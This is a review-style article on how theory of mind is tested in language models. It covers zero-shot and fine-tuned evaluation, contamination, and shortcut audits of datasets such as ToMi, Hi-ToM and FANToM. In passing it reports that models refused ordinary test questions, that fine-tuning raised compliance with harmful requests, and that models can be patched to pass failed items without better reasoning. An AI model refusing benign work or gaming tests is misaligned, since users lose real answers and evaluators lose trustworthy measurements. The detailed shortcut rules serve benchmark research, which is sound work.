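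### The same problem in a different setting

Researchers can keep the logic of a problem and change everything else, instead of changing a detail to reverse the answer. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) did this with two imaginary worlds.

In ContainerWorld, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character has beliefs about the contents and likes one or both fruits, and the model predicts which container they will open. In MovieWorld, the character is at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Action and romance films replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. Each of the 243 situations in one world has a counterpart in the other.

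Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of simple programs. The full program combined beliefs, desires and costs, as people are thought to do, and the others left out one or more of these. GPT-4o agreed best with the full program in both ContainerWorld and MovieWorld, but the agreement was weaker in MovieWorld. The correlation between its predictions in the two worlds was only 0.48.

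The researchers also reversed the task by giving GPT-4o an action and asking what the character believed or wanted. Its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly well across the two worlds (0.78), but its inferences about desires correlated only weakly (0.18).

These correlations may understate GPT-4o's consistency. Waiting 85 minutes is a bigger burden than walking 50 steps, so a sensible person might not make the same choice in both worlds. The full program also chooses the nearer option 85% of the time, and a correlation can be low when most answers are the same.

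A third test avoids the first of these problems because it compares GPT-4o with itself inside a single world. If a model uses one theory to predict actions and to explain them, its answers in the two directions should fit together according to Bayes' rule:

*P*(*m* | *a*, *n*) ∝ *P*(*a*, *n* | *m*) · *P*(*m*).

Here *m* is the mental state to infer, such as a belief, *a* is the action, and *n* is any other information the model has about the character's mind. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a model predicts that Jason will walk to the basket only if he believes the box holds nothing he likes. If he walks there, the model should infer that he holds this belief.

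GPT-4o's inferences did not fit its own predictions in either world. Muchovej and colleagues then used a more lenient test, checking only whether the mental state GPT-4o inferred would lead it to predict the action it had just explained. GPT-4o fell short on that test too. This inconsistency is stronger evidence than a failed story because it doesn't depend on what people would answer. However, the evidence covers only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

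### Size and wording in 41 open models

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) varied the stories more systematically, using 12 moved-object scenarios in 16 versions each. The versions differed in whether the owner saw the move, whether the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the", and the order in which the story mentioned the two locations. A model therefore couldn't do well by always choosing the first or last location mentioned.

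They tested 41 models whose weights anyone can download, and had no need for written answers. For each story, they calculated

log *P*(first location) − log *P*(new location),

using the probabilities that the model gave to each word as the next one. The result should be positive when the owner missed the move and negative when the owner saw it.

In 14 of the 41 models, the result depended reliably on whether the owner had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best models reached 74.5%. A tenfold increase in size added about 8 percentage points, although a model with 13 billion parameters beat others more than twice as large. These models are much weaker than GPT-5, so the study is better evidence of how the ability grows than of its current limits.

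Models were also more likely to choose the first location when the test used "thinks" rather than "looks for", whether or not the owner had seen the move. People may say "John thinks" mostly when John could be wrong, and models could learn that association from text. The 613 people who took the same test showed the same bias, about as strongly as the average model.

### What a failure on an altered story can show

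People also make mistakes on these tests, which is a fair objection to expecting perfection from models. Trott's participants answered correctly only 82.7% of the time on ordinary stories, and changing a verb affected their answers. Shapira and colleagues argue that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have theory of mind in general, but many adults wouldn't meet that standard either.

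The objection is weaker against GPT-4's 2023 results, because people's errors on ordinary stories don't explain why a model would get nearly all the originals right and every transparent-container story wrong. To settle the matter, researchers would need to test people on the altered stories too. Neither Shapira's team nor de Haan's reports doing this, and people could score well below 100% on stories as ambiguous as the one about the flower.

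One failure doesn't disprove an ability, since someone who can add may still make a mistake, but repeated failure on the same kind of story is more than a slip. GPT-4's 97.5% on the original moved-object stories can't have come from a method that reliably works out what each character can see, because that method would also have solved the stories with transparent containers. Altered-story tests are good for ruling out explanations of a high score in this way.

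An altered-story test is much less useful for showing what the model lacks, because the same wrong answer could come from poor reasoning about beliefs, from not realizing that a character can see the object, or from a badly written story. Control questions can help to separate these causes. If a model answers that Adu can see the flower on the suitcase but still predicts that he will look on the chest, the problem is more likely to be its reasoning about Adu's beliefs.

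Passing an altered story shows only that a model can handle that particular change. Most of de Haan's models passed when a friend corrected the label, but the same models failed when the flower was in plain view. Testing only models that were not trained on the task also cannot show whether they are more robust than trained ones. That comparison requires giving both groups the same original and altered stories, as in the 2023 experiment with Curie.

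## Why zero-shot evaluation is thought more robust, and where the argument fails

The case for zero-shot testing doesn't depend only on the 2023 experiment with Curie. It also has a general argument behind it:

1. Every dataset contains accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. In the early milk stories, for example, the word "exited" gave away the answer to the second-order question.
2. A model learns these patterns from labelled examples, meaning stories that come with the correct answers.
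3. A zero-shot model has seen no labelled examples from the dataset.
4. The patterns therefore inflate its score less than they inflate a trained model's score.

The argument works well for patterns as arbitrary as the one with "exited", which a model is unlikely to follow until it has seen the answers. But it shows only that a zero-shot score is likely to be less inflated than a trained model's score, and the zero-shot score could still be much too high.

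### Whether training makes models less robust

Some of the evidence that training can harm a model comes from image recognition. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning, which adjusts every layer of a network, with linear probing, which adjusts only the last layer. Across ten tests, fine-tuning was on average more accurate on images like the training ones (85% against 83%) but less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image (59% against 66%).

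They explain the loss with a simple network whose output for an input *x* is *v*ᵀ*Bx*. The matrix *B* turns the input into features, and the last layer, *v*, weights them. Fine-tuning changes *B* only in the directions that occur in the training data, but it also changes *v*, which applies to every input.

Suppose the correct output is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, and pretraining has already produced the feature *x*₁ + *x*₂. The last layer only has to learn to multiply by 2. Linear probing learns this multiplier even if *x*₂ is zero in every training example. On the same examples, fine-tuning that starts from a multiplier of zero ends up with a feature of about 1.6*x*₁ + *x*₂ and a multiplier of about 1.25. The output is then correct for every training example, but when *x*₂ is not zero, it includes about 1.25*x*₂ instead of 2*x*₂.

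Linear probing uses the same labelled examples as fine-tuning, so learning from labels can't be the whole problem. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning beat fine-tuning alone by ten points on the unfamiliar images. The experiment shows that one way of training can damage a model, but it doesn't show that untrained models are more robust.

Evidence that bears directly on zero-shot models comes from Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested more than 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and on 15 other datasets with questions about material such as news stories and product reviews. All the models except the zero-shot ones had used SQuAD examples, either in training or in the prompt. The researchers worked out how well a fully fine-tuned model usually does on the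 other datasets, given its SQuAD score, and measured

effective robustness = actual score on the other datasets − expected score.

Zero-shot and few-shot models scored well above expectation. GPT-style models also became less robust by this measure as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

However, the model with the best SQuAD score, which was fully fine-tuned, did about as well on the other 15 datasets as the best few-shot model. It counts as less robust only because it scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD, which made its drop on the other datasets larger. A zero-shot model has no such advantage on SQuAD, because it has not been fine-tuned on SQuAD or any of the other datasets.

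Later experiments controlled more closely what the models had seen. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. In one test, the model had seen a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, and had to pick the name when given the description. It was almost always right when the facts were in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong because it chose names that had appeared as answers in training.

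This is a clear case of a model learning an accidental pattern. But the gap nearly disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues had a language model generate rephrasings and inferences from the same facts and added them to the training data. The result also doesn't favour zero-shot testing as such, since the model that was neither trained on the facts nor given them in its prompt did little better than chance.

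In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that many earlier comparisons of the two methods were unfair. They criticise Awadalla's team, for example, for making only two to five passes over the training data. In their own experiments, Ghosh, Das and colleagues gave 18 models strings of symbols from artificial grammars, either as training data or in the prompt. Fine-tuning worked better than prompting for recognising new strings from the same grammar, and the two methods did equally well on other grammars.

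Training on written reasoning can even improve a model's performance on subjects the training didn't cover. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems and tested it on coding and science questions as well. The table shows its scores as percentages.

| Training data | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
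| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Long written reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Same problems, final summary and answer only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Lower-quality solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

After one pass over the data, the model had improved at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere, and some of its other scores had fallen. After eight passes, most of those scores had risen above where they started. Weaker models gained little from the same data and tended to write longer responses without reasoning better. The training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

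Many of the supervised models in the theory-of-mind studies were trained on bare answers, which contain even less reasoning than the summaries in the third row. Their poor transfer may therefore be due more to the training data than to supervised fine-tuning itself.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is similarly mixed. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) popularised the view in its title, although its models still needed supervised training first to stabilise the format of their answers. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning improved scores most on unfamiliar problems. But *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning on unfamiliar image-and-text problems once the researchers removed the hardest training examples.

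Training on labelled examples can therefore make a model less robust, but it doesn't have to.

### Patterns that match a model's habits

A model can benefit from a pattern without any training on the dataset if the pattern happens to match a habit it already has. Suppose a model tends to name whichever place the story mentioned last, as GPT-3 did on ToMi. Sally has put the milk in the fridge and left the kitchen, and the story ends in one of two ways:

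- Anne takes the milk out of the fridge and puts it in the pantry.
- Anne puts the milk in the pantry after taking it out of the fridge.

Sally believes the milk is in the fridge in both versions. The model wrongly answers "pantry" to the first and correctly answers "fridge" to the second. On a hundred stories worded like the second, it would score 100% without working out what Sally knows.

Other habits depend on what the story is about. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives an example in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because people usually keep forks there. That model would answer incorrectly if Sally had moved the fork from the bedroom to the kitchen.

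The wording of the question can also raise models' scores. Trott and colleagues found that models are more likely to choose an object's first location when the test sentence uses "thinks". A test that contained only false-belief stories, where the first location is the correct answer, and always asked what someone "thinks" would therefore make models look better than they are.

Models probably pick up habits from ordinary text that can help them on many datasets, even without fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model could use the same habits, and its score might still be more inflated than a zero-shot score. But a high zero-shot score doesn't show that a dataset is free of patterns that these habits can exploit.

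### What a zero-shot model may already have seen

A model tested zero-shot may have trained on the test questions without the researchers knowing. Many benchmarks are freely available on the web, so they can easily end up in training data. As *BAITBENCH* (2026) explains, searching the training data for exact copies isn't enough to rule this out, because test items can also get in as paraphrases or through other datasets based on the benchmark.

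Outside researchers can't search the training data of closed models such as GPT-5. Hu and colleagues also describe a risk they call "training away", in which researchers send difficult questions to a company's model and the company later uses those questions to update it. The model then passes the questions it used to fail, but its reasoning may be no better. They compare this to a program that "learns" multiplication by adding each problem it gets wrong to a table of answers. They don't show that any company has done this with theory-of-mind stories, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

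One recommendation is to test models that anyone can download, because these don't change after release. But such a model may already have been trained on the test. Trott's stories, for example, were new when his team first used them in 2023, but many of the 41 models in the 2026 study came out later. To rule out contamination, researchers need either a model older than the test or access to the model's training data.

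A model can also have an advantage on a test it has never seen. When Wilf and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a plain prompt, it answered 89% of the false-belief questions in BigToM correctly but only 25.5% of those in ToMi. They point out that GPT-4 had helped to write BigToM, which may have made the stories easier for it.

Training on the same type of task is harder to rule out than training on the test itself. Developers often teach models to follow instructions using large collections of tasks, and at least one public instruction-tuning task consists of false-belief stories. In *task151 tomqa find location easy clean*, characters enter and leave rooms and move objects, and the model must say where an object is or where someone will look for it. The task's instructions describe the same three situations as the milk stories.

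The numbered name follows the same style as the task names that *SUPERNOVA* (2026) lists from Natural Instructions, a large public collection, so the stories probably come from there. This doesn't show which models have trained on them. But a model that had trained on them could then be tested on ToMi and still count as zero-shot, because it had never trained on ToMi itself. The advantage could be large, since training on similar stories from ExploreToM raised one model's ToMi score by 27 points.

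### When a zero-shot score is too low

Zero-shot scores can also underestimate a model's ability, because a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for the test has to work out from the prompt what kind of answer is required. When Wilf and colleagues left the answer options out of ToMi, one model replied that Charlotte would look for the melon in the front yard. Both containers were in the front yard, so the answer wasn't wrong, but it didn't identify which one she would choose. Some models also declined to answer, as GPT-3.5 had in the 2023 experiment, and such refusals can push a score below chance.

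A small change in the prompt can even reverse the ranking of two models. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 did far better than GPT-4 on ToMi's false-belief questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning nearly tripled GPT-4's score and cut GPT-3.5's from 67% to 34%, which put GPT-4 well ahead.

Prompts don't always matter this much. Trott and colleagues gave 21 models the same stories in two formats. The models averaged 62% when answering a question and 59.4% when completing a sentence, and the best models didn't benefit from the question format.

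The stories can require abilities other than theory of mind, as the transparent-bag story does. Psychologists have had the same problem with children, some of whom pass simpler versions of tasks they otherwise fail. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Strachan and colleagues in which people also did worse on altered stories like Ullman's. The models did much worse than the people, so the difficulty of the stories doesn't fully explain the models' failures.

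Extra detail can also mislead. If a story states that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned it and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list the other abilities a test requires and add control questions to check for them.

### Giving every model the same training

If researchers can't find out what each model has trained on, they could give all the models the same extra training before comparing them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) recommends this, which is nearly the opposite of zero-shot testing. The paper compares it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage and which the organisers allowed for everyone instead of banning.

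They tested 56 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size and training, they fitted the equation

accuracy = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*.

Here *C* is the amount of computation used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage over older models with the same amount of computation.

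That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other datasets for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The advantage shrank to about half a point on each test.

They also deliberately created a similar gap by fine-tuning only some of the older models on the task data. The gap disappeared when both groups then received the same fine-tuning. This suggests that the newer models had done better mainly because they had already been trained more on this kind of task.

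Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, newer and older models did about equally well when the researchers checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability. When the same questions listed the options and asked the model to pick one, the newer models were 11 to 12 points ahead. The newer models had improved at the multiple-choice format rather than at the underlying questions.

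Which method to use depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Test every model as released | How well does each model do on these stories now, whatever it has trained on? |
| Train every model on the same data, then test on similar items | Which model does best after the same preparation? |
| Train every model on the same data, then test on a different kind of item | How much of what each model learns carries over? |

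Someone choosing a chatbot needs zero-shot evaluation, because they will use the model as it is. Evaluation after fine-tuning suits a researcher who wants to know whether a newer model is better or has only had more training on similar tasks, and it can also help to check the dataset.

The second method would probably work less well for theory of mind than it did for exams. Models with more pretraining still scored higher on MMLU after the extra training, whereas Zhong's two models scored almost the same on ExploreToM after training. If a shortcut explains the similar scores, equal training would make a weak model look as good as a strong one. Researchers could reduce this risk by training every model on one dataset and comparing them on another that doesn't share its shortcuts.

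## Auditing datasets for shortcuts

To pick two datasets that don't share shortcuts, researchers need to know which shortcuts each one contains. People are bad at noticing them, because someone following a story has no reason to check whether the longer answer is usually the right one. A shortcut audit checks a finished dataset for patterns that a machine could exploit.

The simplest audit is to fine-tune a small model on the dataset and treat a near-perfect score as a warning about the questions.

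### A survey of 16 studies

Soubki and Rambow surveyed 16 studies. Nearly all had checked their questions for problems that people would notice, but fewer than half had checked for patterns that only a machine might exploit. By their count, models beat people on at least one measure in five studies, none of which had checked for such patterns.

| Dataset | Best zero-shot average (%) | Human average (%) | Questions |
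|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME | 58.9 | 70.6 | 446 |
| BigToM | 84.5 | 86 | 5,000 |
| Strachan and colleagues' tests | 88.2 | 89.2 | 105 |
| MoToMQA | 88.6 | 90.4 | 70 |
| SimpleToM | 89.5 | none at the time | 3,441 |

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. In the four studies with human scores, the best zero-shot model scored lower than people on average and beat them only on part of the test. Three of the datasets are also too small for fine-tuning to be practical, which could explain why nobody had tried it.

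Soubki and Rambow guessed that models did better than people on SimpleToM. The 89.5% score came from a prompt that told the model to think about what each person was aware of. The updated paper, *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), reports that people tested on 50 of the stories did well on all three kinds of question. Without hints like the one in that prompt, GPT-5 scored 98.5% on one kind and only 40% on another.

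Soubki and Rambow's own experiment is more informative. They fine-tuned three small models (BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5-base) on two datasets from the table and two others. The largest model has about 248 million parameters. The scores below are averages over the three models. Guessing would score about 50% on each kind of question.

| Dataset | Kind of question | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
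| SimpleToM | Is the character aware of the problem? | 100 |
| SimpleToM | Was the character's behaviour reasonable? | 100 |
| SimpleToM | What will the character do? | 96.6 |
| BigToM | Initial belief not stated | 96.7 |
| BigToM | Initial belief stated | 92.8 |
| FANToM | Yes/no | 65.8 |
| FANToM | Multiple-choice | 49.3 |
| Common-ToM | Yes/no | 61.3 |

They conclude that SimpleToM and BigToM are either much easier than other datasets or contain patterns that untrained models exploit.

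### What a near-perfect score means

In one SimpleToM story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips. Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable.

Every story in the dataset has a character who is unaware of the problem, so the answer to the awareness question is always "no" and the answer to the question about reasonable behaviour is always "yes". A model can get 100% on both by learning one word for each. In the remaining question, about what the character will do next, the right answer is always what someone unaware of the problem would do, so a model could learn to avoid options in which the character raises an alarm.

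But this pattern can't explain models' zero-shot answers to the question about reasonable behaviour. Always answering "yes" would score 100%, yet Gu and colleagues report 15.3% for GPT-4o and 9.6% for Claude 3 Opus, which usually judged that characters like Mary had behaved unreasonably. A dataset can contain a pattern that is easy to learn from the answers during fine-tuning but doesn't raise zero-shot scores.

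The awareness question is harder to interpret. Most of the stronger models scored above 95%, which could come from understanding the stories or from a tendency to answer "no". We can't tell which from the score without stories in which the character knows about the problem. The constant answers also make the large gain on SimpleToM that *Social-R1* reported harder to interpret, because a model that had only become more willing to call behaviour reasonable would also have improved.

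BigToM has a different weakness. Its stories often state that a character "sees" or "does not notice" a change, and Gu and colleagues argue that a model can often succeed by matching those words. It is debatable whether this is a shortcut, because a person would use the same words to work out what the character believes. A small model that learns to choose the outdated belief after "does not notice" has learned a correct rule, but one too narrow to cover Mary's story, which never mentions what she noticed.

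A high score after training can mean that the dataset has a shortcut, or only that the task is easy to learn. A model that had learned to reason about beliefs would also score close to 100%. These models are small, so they are less likely to have learned this, but their size doesn't rule it out. To find out, researchers would have to test the trained models on stories where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

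### An audit in two parts

Fine-tuning can show that a dataset has a problem, but it can't identify the problem. Zhong and colleagues designed an audit to check for specific patterns and applied it to eight datasets.

In one part of the audit, a language model reads a small, varied sample of questions with their answers and proposes rules that might give the right answer without any reasoning about minds. One such rule might be "name the container mentioned last". The researchers turn each rule *h* into a short program and run it on *n* other questions from the same dataset. Its accuracy is

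*A*(*h*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ],

where *x*ᵢ is a story with its question, *y*ᵢ is the right answer, and **1** counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They accept the rule as a plausible shortcut if

*A*(*h*) − *A*₀ ≥ 0.2.

The baseline *A*₀ is the score from random guessing or from always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. The difference must also be statistically significant. The researchers repeat the search three times.

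The other part looks for links between superficial features of an answer option, such as its length, and whether the option is correct. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*z*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*z*, *y*) / (*p*(*z*) *p*(*y*))].

Here *Z* is the feature and *Y* is whether the option is correct. Dividing by the entropy of *Y*, the total uncertainty about whether an option is correct, gives a score from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). The researchers average the scores across all features and flag the dataset if the average is at least 0.15.

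Suppose a dataset has 100 questions with two options each, and the longer option is correct 80 times.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Longer option | 80 | 20 |
| Shorter option | 20 | 80 |

Dividing by the 200 options gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. If length and correctness were unrelated, each would be 0.25. The mutual information is therefore

2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28.

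Half the options are correct, so the entropy is 1 and the normalised score is also 0.28, well above the threshold. However, averaging can hide a single strong pattern. If the audit also measured one feature with no link to correctness, the average would fall to 0.14 and the dataset would pass. The rule-based part could still detect this pattern, since "choose the longer option" would beat guessing by 30 points.

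No rule can meet the 20-point threshold if one answer is right more than 80% of the time, because fewer than 20 points are left to gain. The audit would therefore miss the shortcut in SimpleToM's awareness questions on their own, where answering "no" every time would score 100%. The score a rule needs also varies between datasets. It is 70% on a balanced two-option test, but much lower on Hi-ToM, where *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* puts the score from guessing at 6.7%.

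ExploreToM has a milder version of the same problem. Lu and colleagues report that the right answer is "yes" for 22% of its questions and "no" for 4%. A model that answered "yes" to every yes/no question would therefore get about 85% of them right.

### The Hi-ToM rule

Zhong and colleagues flagged four of the eight datasets: ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM. OpenToM, ToMATO and two datasets with video (MMToM and MuMA-ToM) passed.

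Hi-ToM had the most serious shortcut, which is to name the place where the object was when the outermost character left. In "Where does Anne think Emma thinks Noah thinks Sally thinks the milk is?", Anne is the outermost character. Zhong and colleagues report that this rule scores 95% overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions.

Here is a short story of the same kind. Anne, Sally, Noah, Emma and Jack are in the kitchen, and the milk is in the fridge. They leave one at a time:

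1. Anne moves the milk to the pantry and leaves.
2. Sally leaves.
3. Noah moves the milk to the cupboard and leaves.
4. Emma moves the milk to a basket and leaves.
5. Jack leaves.

The milk was in the pantry when Anne left, so the rule gives "pantry", which is correct because Anne saw none of the later moves. The rule depends only on when Anne left, not on the other three people in the question.

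However, the rule doesn't always work as worded. If the question is where Emma thinks Noah thinks Sally thinks Anne thinks the milk is, the rule gives "basket", where the milk was when Emma left. The right answer is still "pantry", since Emma watched Anne leave before the later moves. In simple stories like this one, the right answer is where the object was when the first of the named characters left. The published rule would get only about half of the fourth-order questions right in such stories, so Zhong and colleagues may have used a rule closer to the correct one than their description suggests.

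An even cruder rule, which is to ignore the question and give the object's location when the first person left, also works well here. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters, so 80% of the time it includes the first person to leave, and the rule is correct. In the other 20%, the answer is where the object was when the second person left. That person moves the object only half the time, so the rule is also right in half of these cases, for a total of 90%.

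The same calculation for the other orders gives scores that rise as the questions get harder. These scores are close to those of Sarangi and Salam's model trained only on fourth-order questions.

| Order of question | Rule that ignores the question (%) | Model trained on fourth-order questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 39 | 35.0 |
| Second | 61 | 52.5 |
| Third | 78 | 73.3 |
| Fourth | 90 | 85.8 |

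The calculation assumes stories with one round of exits, no lying and nobody moving the object back. Hi-ToM also has longer stories and ones in which characters lie, so the match doesn't prove that the model learned this rule. But it does show how deeper questions can be easier for a model that isn't reasoning about nested beliefs, because a question that names more characters is more likely to include the one who left first.

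*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) checked where in the story the correct container appeared, because in earlier datasets it was always one of the last two. In Hi-ToM, the four quarters of the story contained 28.7%, 27.2%, 18.8% and 25.3% of the correct answers. This rules out a shortcut based on position alone, but not one based on who left when.

Models without task-specific training don't seem to use the Hi-ToM shortcut either. GPT-4o scored 46% on fourth-order questions in Lu et al.'s test. He et al. found a different pattern in GPT-4, which gave the same answer to the fourth-order question as to the first-order one 59.8% of the time. The correct answers match in only 22.2% of cases, so this pattern would have lowered its score.

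### Rules that work on the easy questions

The case against ToMi is weaker. Zhong and colleagues list two main rules:

- If the question contains "really" or "now", name the last container (100% correct).
- If it contains "beginning", name the first container (98% correct).

These are the control questions about reality and memory. Naming the last container is a sensible way to answer the reality question, because that is where the object is. Neither rule works for a question about what someone believes.

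The researchers report that the two rules reach 75% across ToMi. If a third of the questions are controls, the score on the belief questions must be about 63%, or 13 points above guessing between two containers. That wouldn't meet the audit's threshold, so these rules don't show that a model can answer ToMi's belief questions without tracking beliefs.

The rules for ExploreToM have a similar limitation. When a question asks which room something is in and the story has only one room, naming that room is right 98% of the time. Zhong and colleagues report that this rule applies to 58% of the questions. For the remaining questions, naming the most recently mentioned container is right 72% of the time. Together the two rules answer 87% of the questions correctly, or 91% with a third rule for questions about the beginning of the story.

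The one-room questions hardly test theory of mind, so a model can score high overall while doing poorly on the rest. The 58% and 42% add up to 100% without the yes/no questions, which make up about a quarter of ExploreToM by Lu and colleagues' count. Zhong and colleagues may have audited a subset without them, in which case they would have missed the bias towards "yes".

### Two verdicts on FANToM

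Soubki and Rambow's small models did badly on FANToM even after training, which suggests that it has no easy shortcut. Zhong and colleagues flagged it, mainly because of two patterns in the wording:

- When a question asks whether someone knows a fact, answering "yes" if that person's name appears in a shortened version of the conversation is right 85% of the time.
- When a question about a fact has two options and one contains the phrase "does not provide", the other option is always correct.

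A trained model might be expected to find such simple rules if they work, but the small models may have failed because Soubki and Rambow limited inputs to 512 tokens, while FANToM's full conversations can exceed 1,000. A model can't check whether a name appears in a passage that has been cut off. The rule also requires matching a name in the question to one in the conversation, which is harder to learn than always giving the same answer.

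The two teams also covered different questions. Soubki and Rambow dropped the free-response questions, and the rule that gave Zhong and colleagues a perfect score applies only to questions about facts. Neither rule answers the questions about what an absent character believes. Flan-T5-XL scored 93.4% on those after training in 2023, but it is more than ten times the size of Flan-T5-base, so the small models' low scores could reflect their own limits more than the quality of the dataset.

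Soubki and Rambow consider their FANToM results roughly in line with the original ones, but the two studies scored answers differently. The trained model in the original study scored 53.7% when it got credit only for answering every question in a linked set correctly. Soubki and Rambow's 49.3% is the score on individual questions, which is no better than guessing.

The models' low scores on Common-ToM are more convincing. After the same training, Flan-T5-base reached 67.5% and Mistral-7B reached 64.0%, so a larger model doesn't seem to do better. But the training data came from only three phone calls, which may be too few to learn either the task or a shortcut.

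### What a clean audit can show

An audit that finds no shortcuts shows only that none of the patterns it checked for met its thresholds. Soubki and Rambow likewise note that a low score after fine-tuning doesn't mean a dataset is free of shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts and acknowledge that some may remain in the datasets that passed.

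OpenToM has the best record so far. It is the only dataset in Soubki and Rambow's survey whose creators looked for shortcuts and corrected them, and it passed Zhong and colleagues' audit. But their supervised model's OpenToM score dropped after tiny edits to the stories, which suggests that the audit missed some cues.

Zhong and colleagues think questions that require only tracking objects and people are more prone to shortcuts than questions about intentions. This is plausible, but eight datasets are too few to establish it. OpenToM also passed, even though most of its categories concern objects and their locations.

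A flag shows that a rule would work, but not that any model follows it. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to test this for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that are common but shouldn't affect the answer. It writes each one as a test that a computer can run on any text. Another language model then edits texts to change the pattern, and researchers check whether the classifier's answer changes. For FANToM, researchers could add someone's name to a conversation without changing what that person heard, then check whether the model becomes more likely to answer that the person knows the fact.

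Zhong and colleagues regard the four flagged datasets as acceptable for testing models but harmful for training, which can teach models the shortcut and make them worse on other datasets. GPT-4o's zero-shot scores give this some support. They were more than ten points below the shortcut's on all four, so GPT-4o can't have been following the shortcuts consistently. The distinction between testing and training is less reassuring for a newer model that may already have trained on similar stories.

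## Designing the stories, questions and scoring of a fixed test

Audits can find shortcuts only after a dataset is built, and many shortcuts are easier to prevent than to find. In a fixed test, where every model gets the same questions, designers can block shortcuts through their choice of stories, answer key, questions and scoring. Each safeguard has a drawback, usually longer stories, more checking or a score that is harder to interpret.

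### Stories that resist simple rules

ToMi's generating program can produce only twelve plots, so a random split would put nearly all of them in both the training and test sets, and only the names and objects in the test would be new. Reserving whole plots for the test stops a trained model from relying on plots it has memorised. Fine-tuned Curie's failures on new plots in 2023 show how much this can matter.

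Designers should publish training and test sets with different plots, not just different topics, even if they expect everyone to test zero-shot. Kim and colleagues tested their trained models on FANToM conversations about new topics, but those conversations followed the same pattern as the training ones, with people leaving, missing something and coming back. They also wrote that FANToM was not meant for training, yet Sarangi and Salam later trained on it. Splitting by plot requires many more plots, including several in the test set, because one consistent mistake on a single plot can distort the whole score.

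Soubki and Rambow recommend adding irrelevant sentences and rephrasing the same task in several ways. Irrelevant sentences prevent a model from using rules about position, such as "read the second sentence". Adding them lowered the accuracy of all four networks tested on the 2018 milk stories. Paraphrases prevent it from using rules that depend on one word, such as "exited". Both changes can also introduce problems unrelated to beliefs. A reader may assume that an odd detail matters, or be unsure whether someone who "flew from the kitchen" has left it, so people need to check the new sentences.

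Narrators can also give the answer away by mentioning that Carlos didn't see someone move the apple and so doesn't know where it is. Kim and colleagues chose conversations for FANToM partly because people rarely spell this out when they talk. But the conversations are long, and models did worse with a whole conversation than with only the relevant part, so the longer version also tests how well they find that part.

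Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used two further safeguards in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, a study of how models represent beliefs internally. In one of their stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model must complete the sentence "Carol thinks the cup is".

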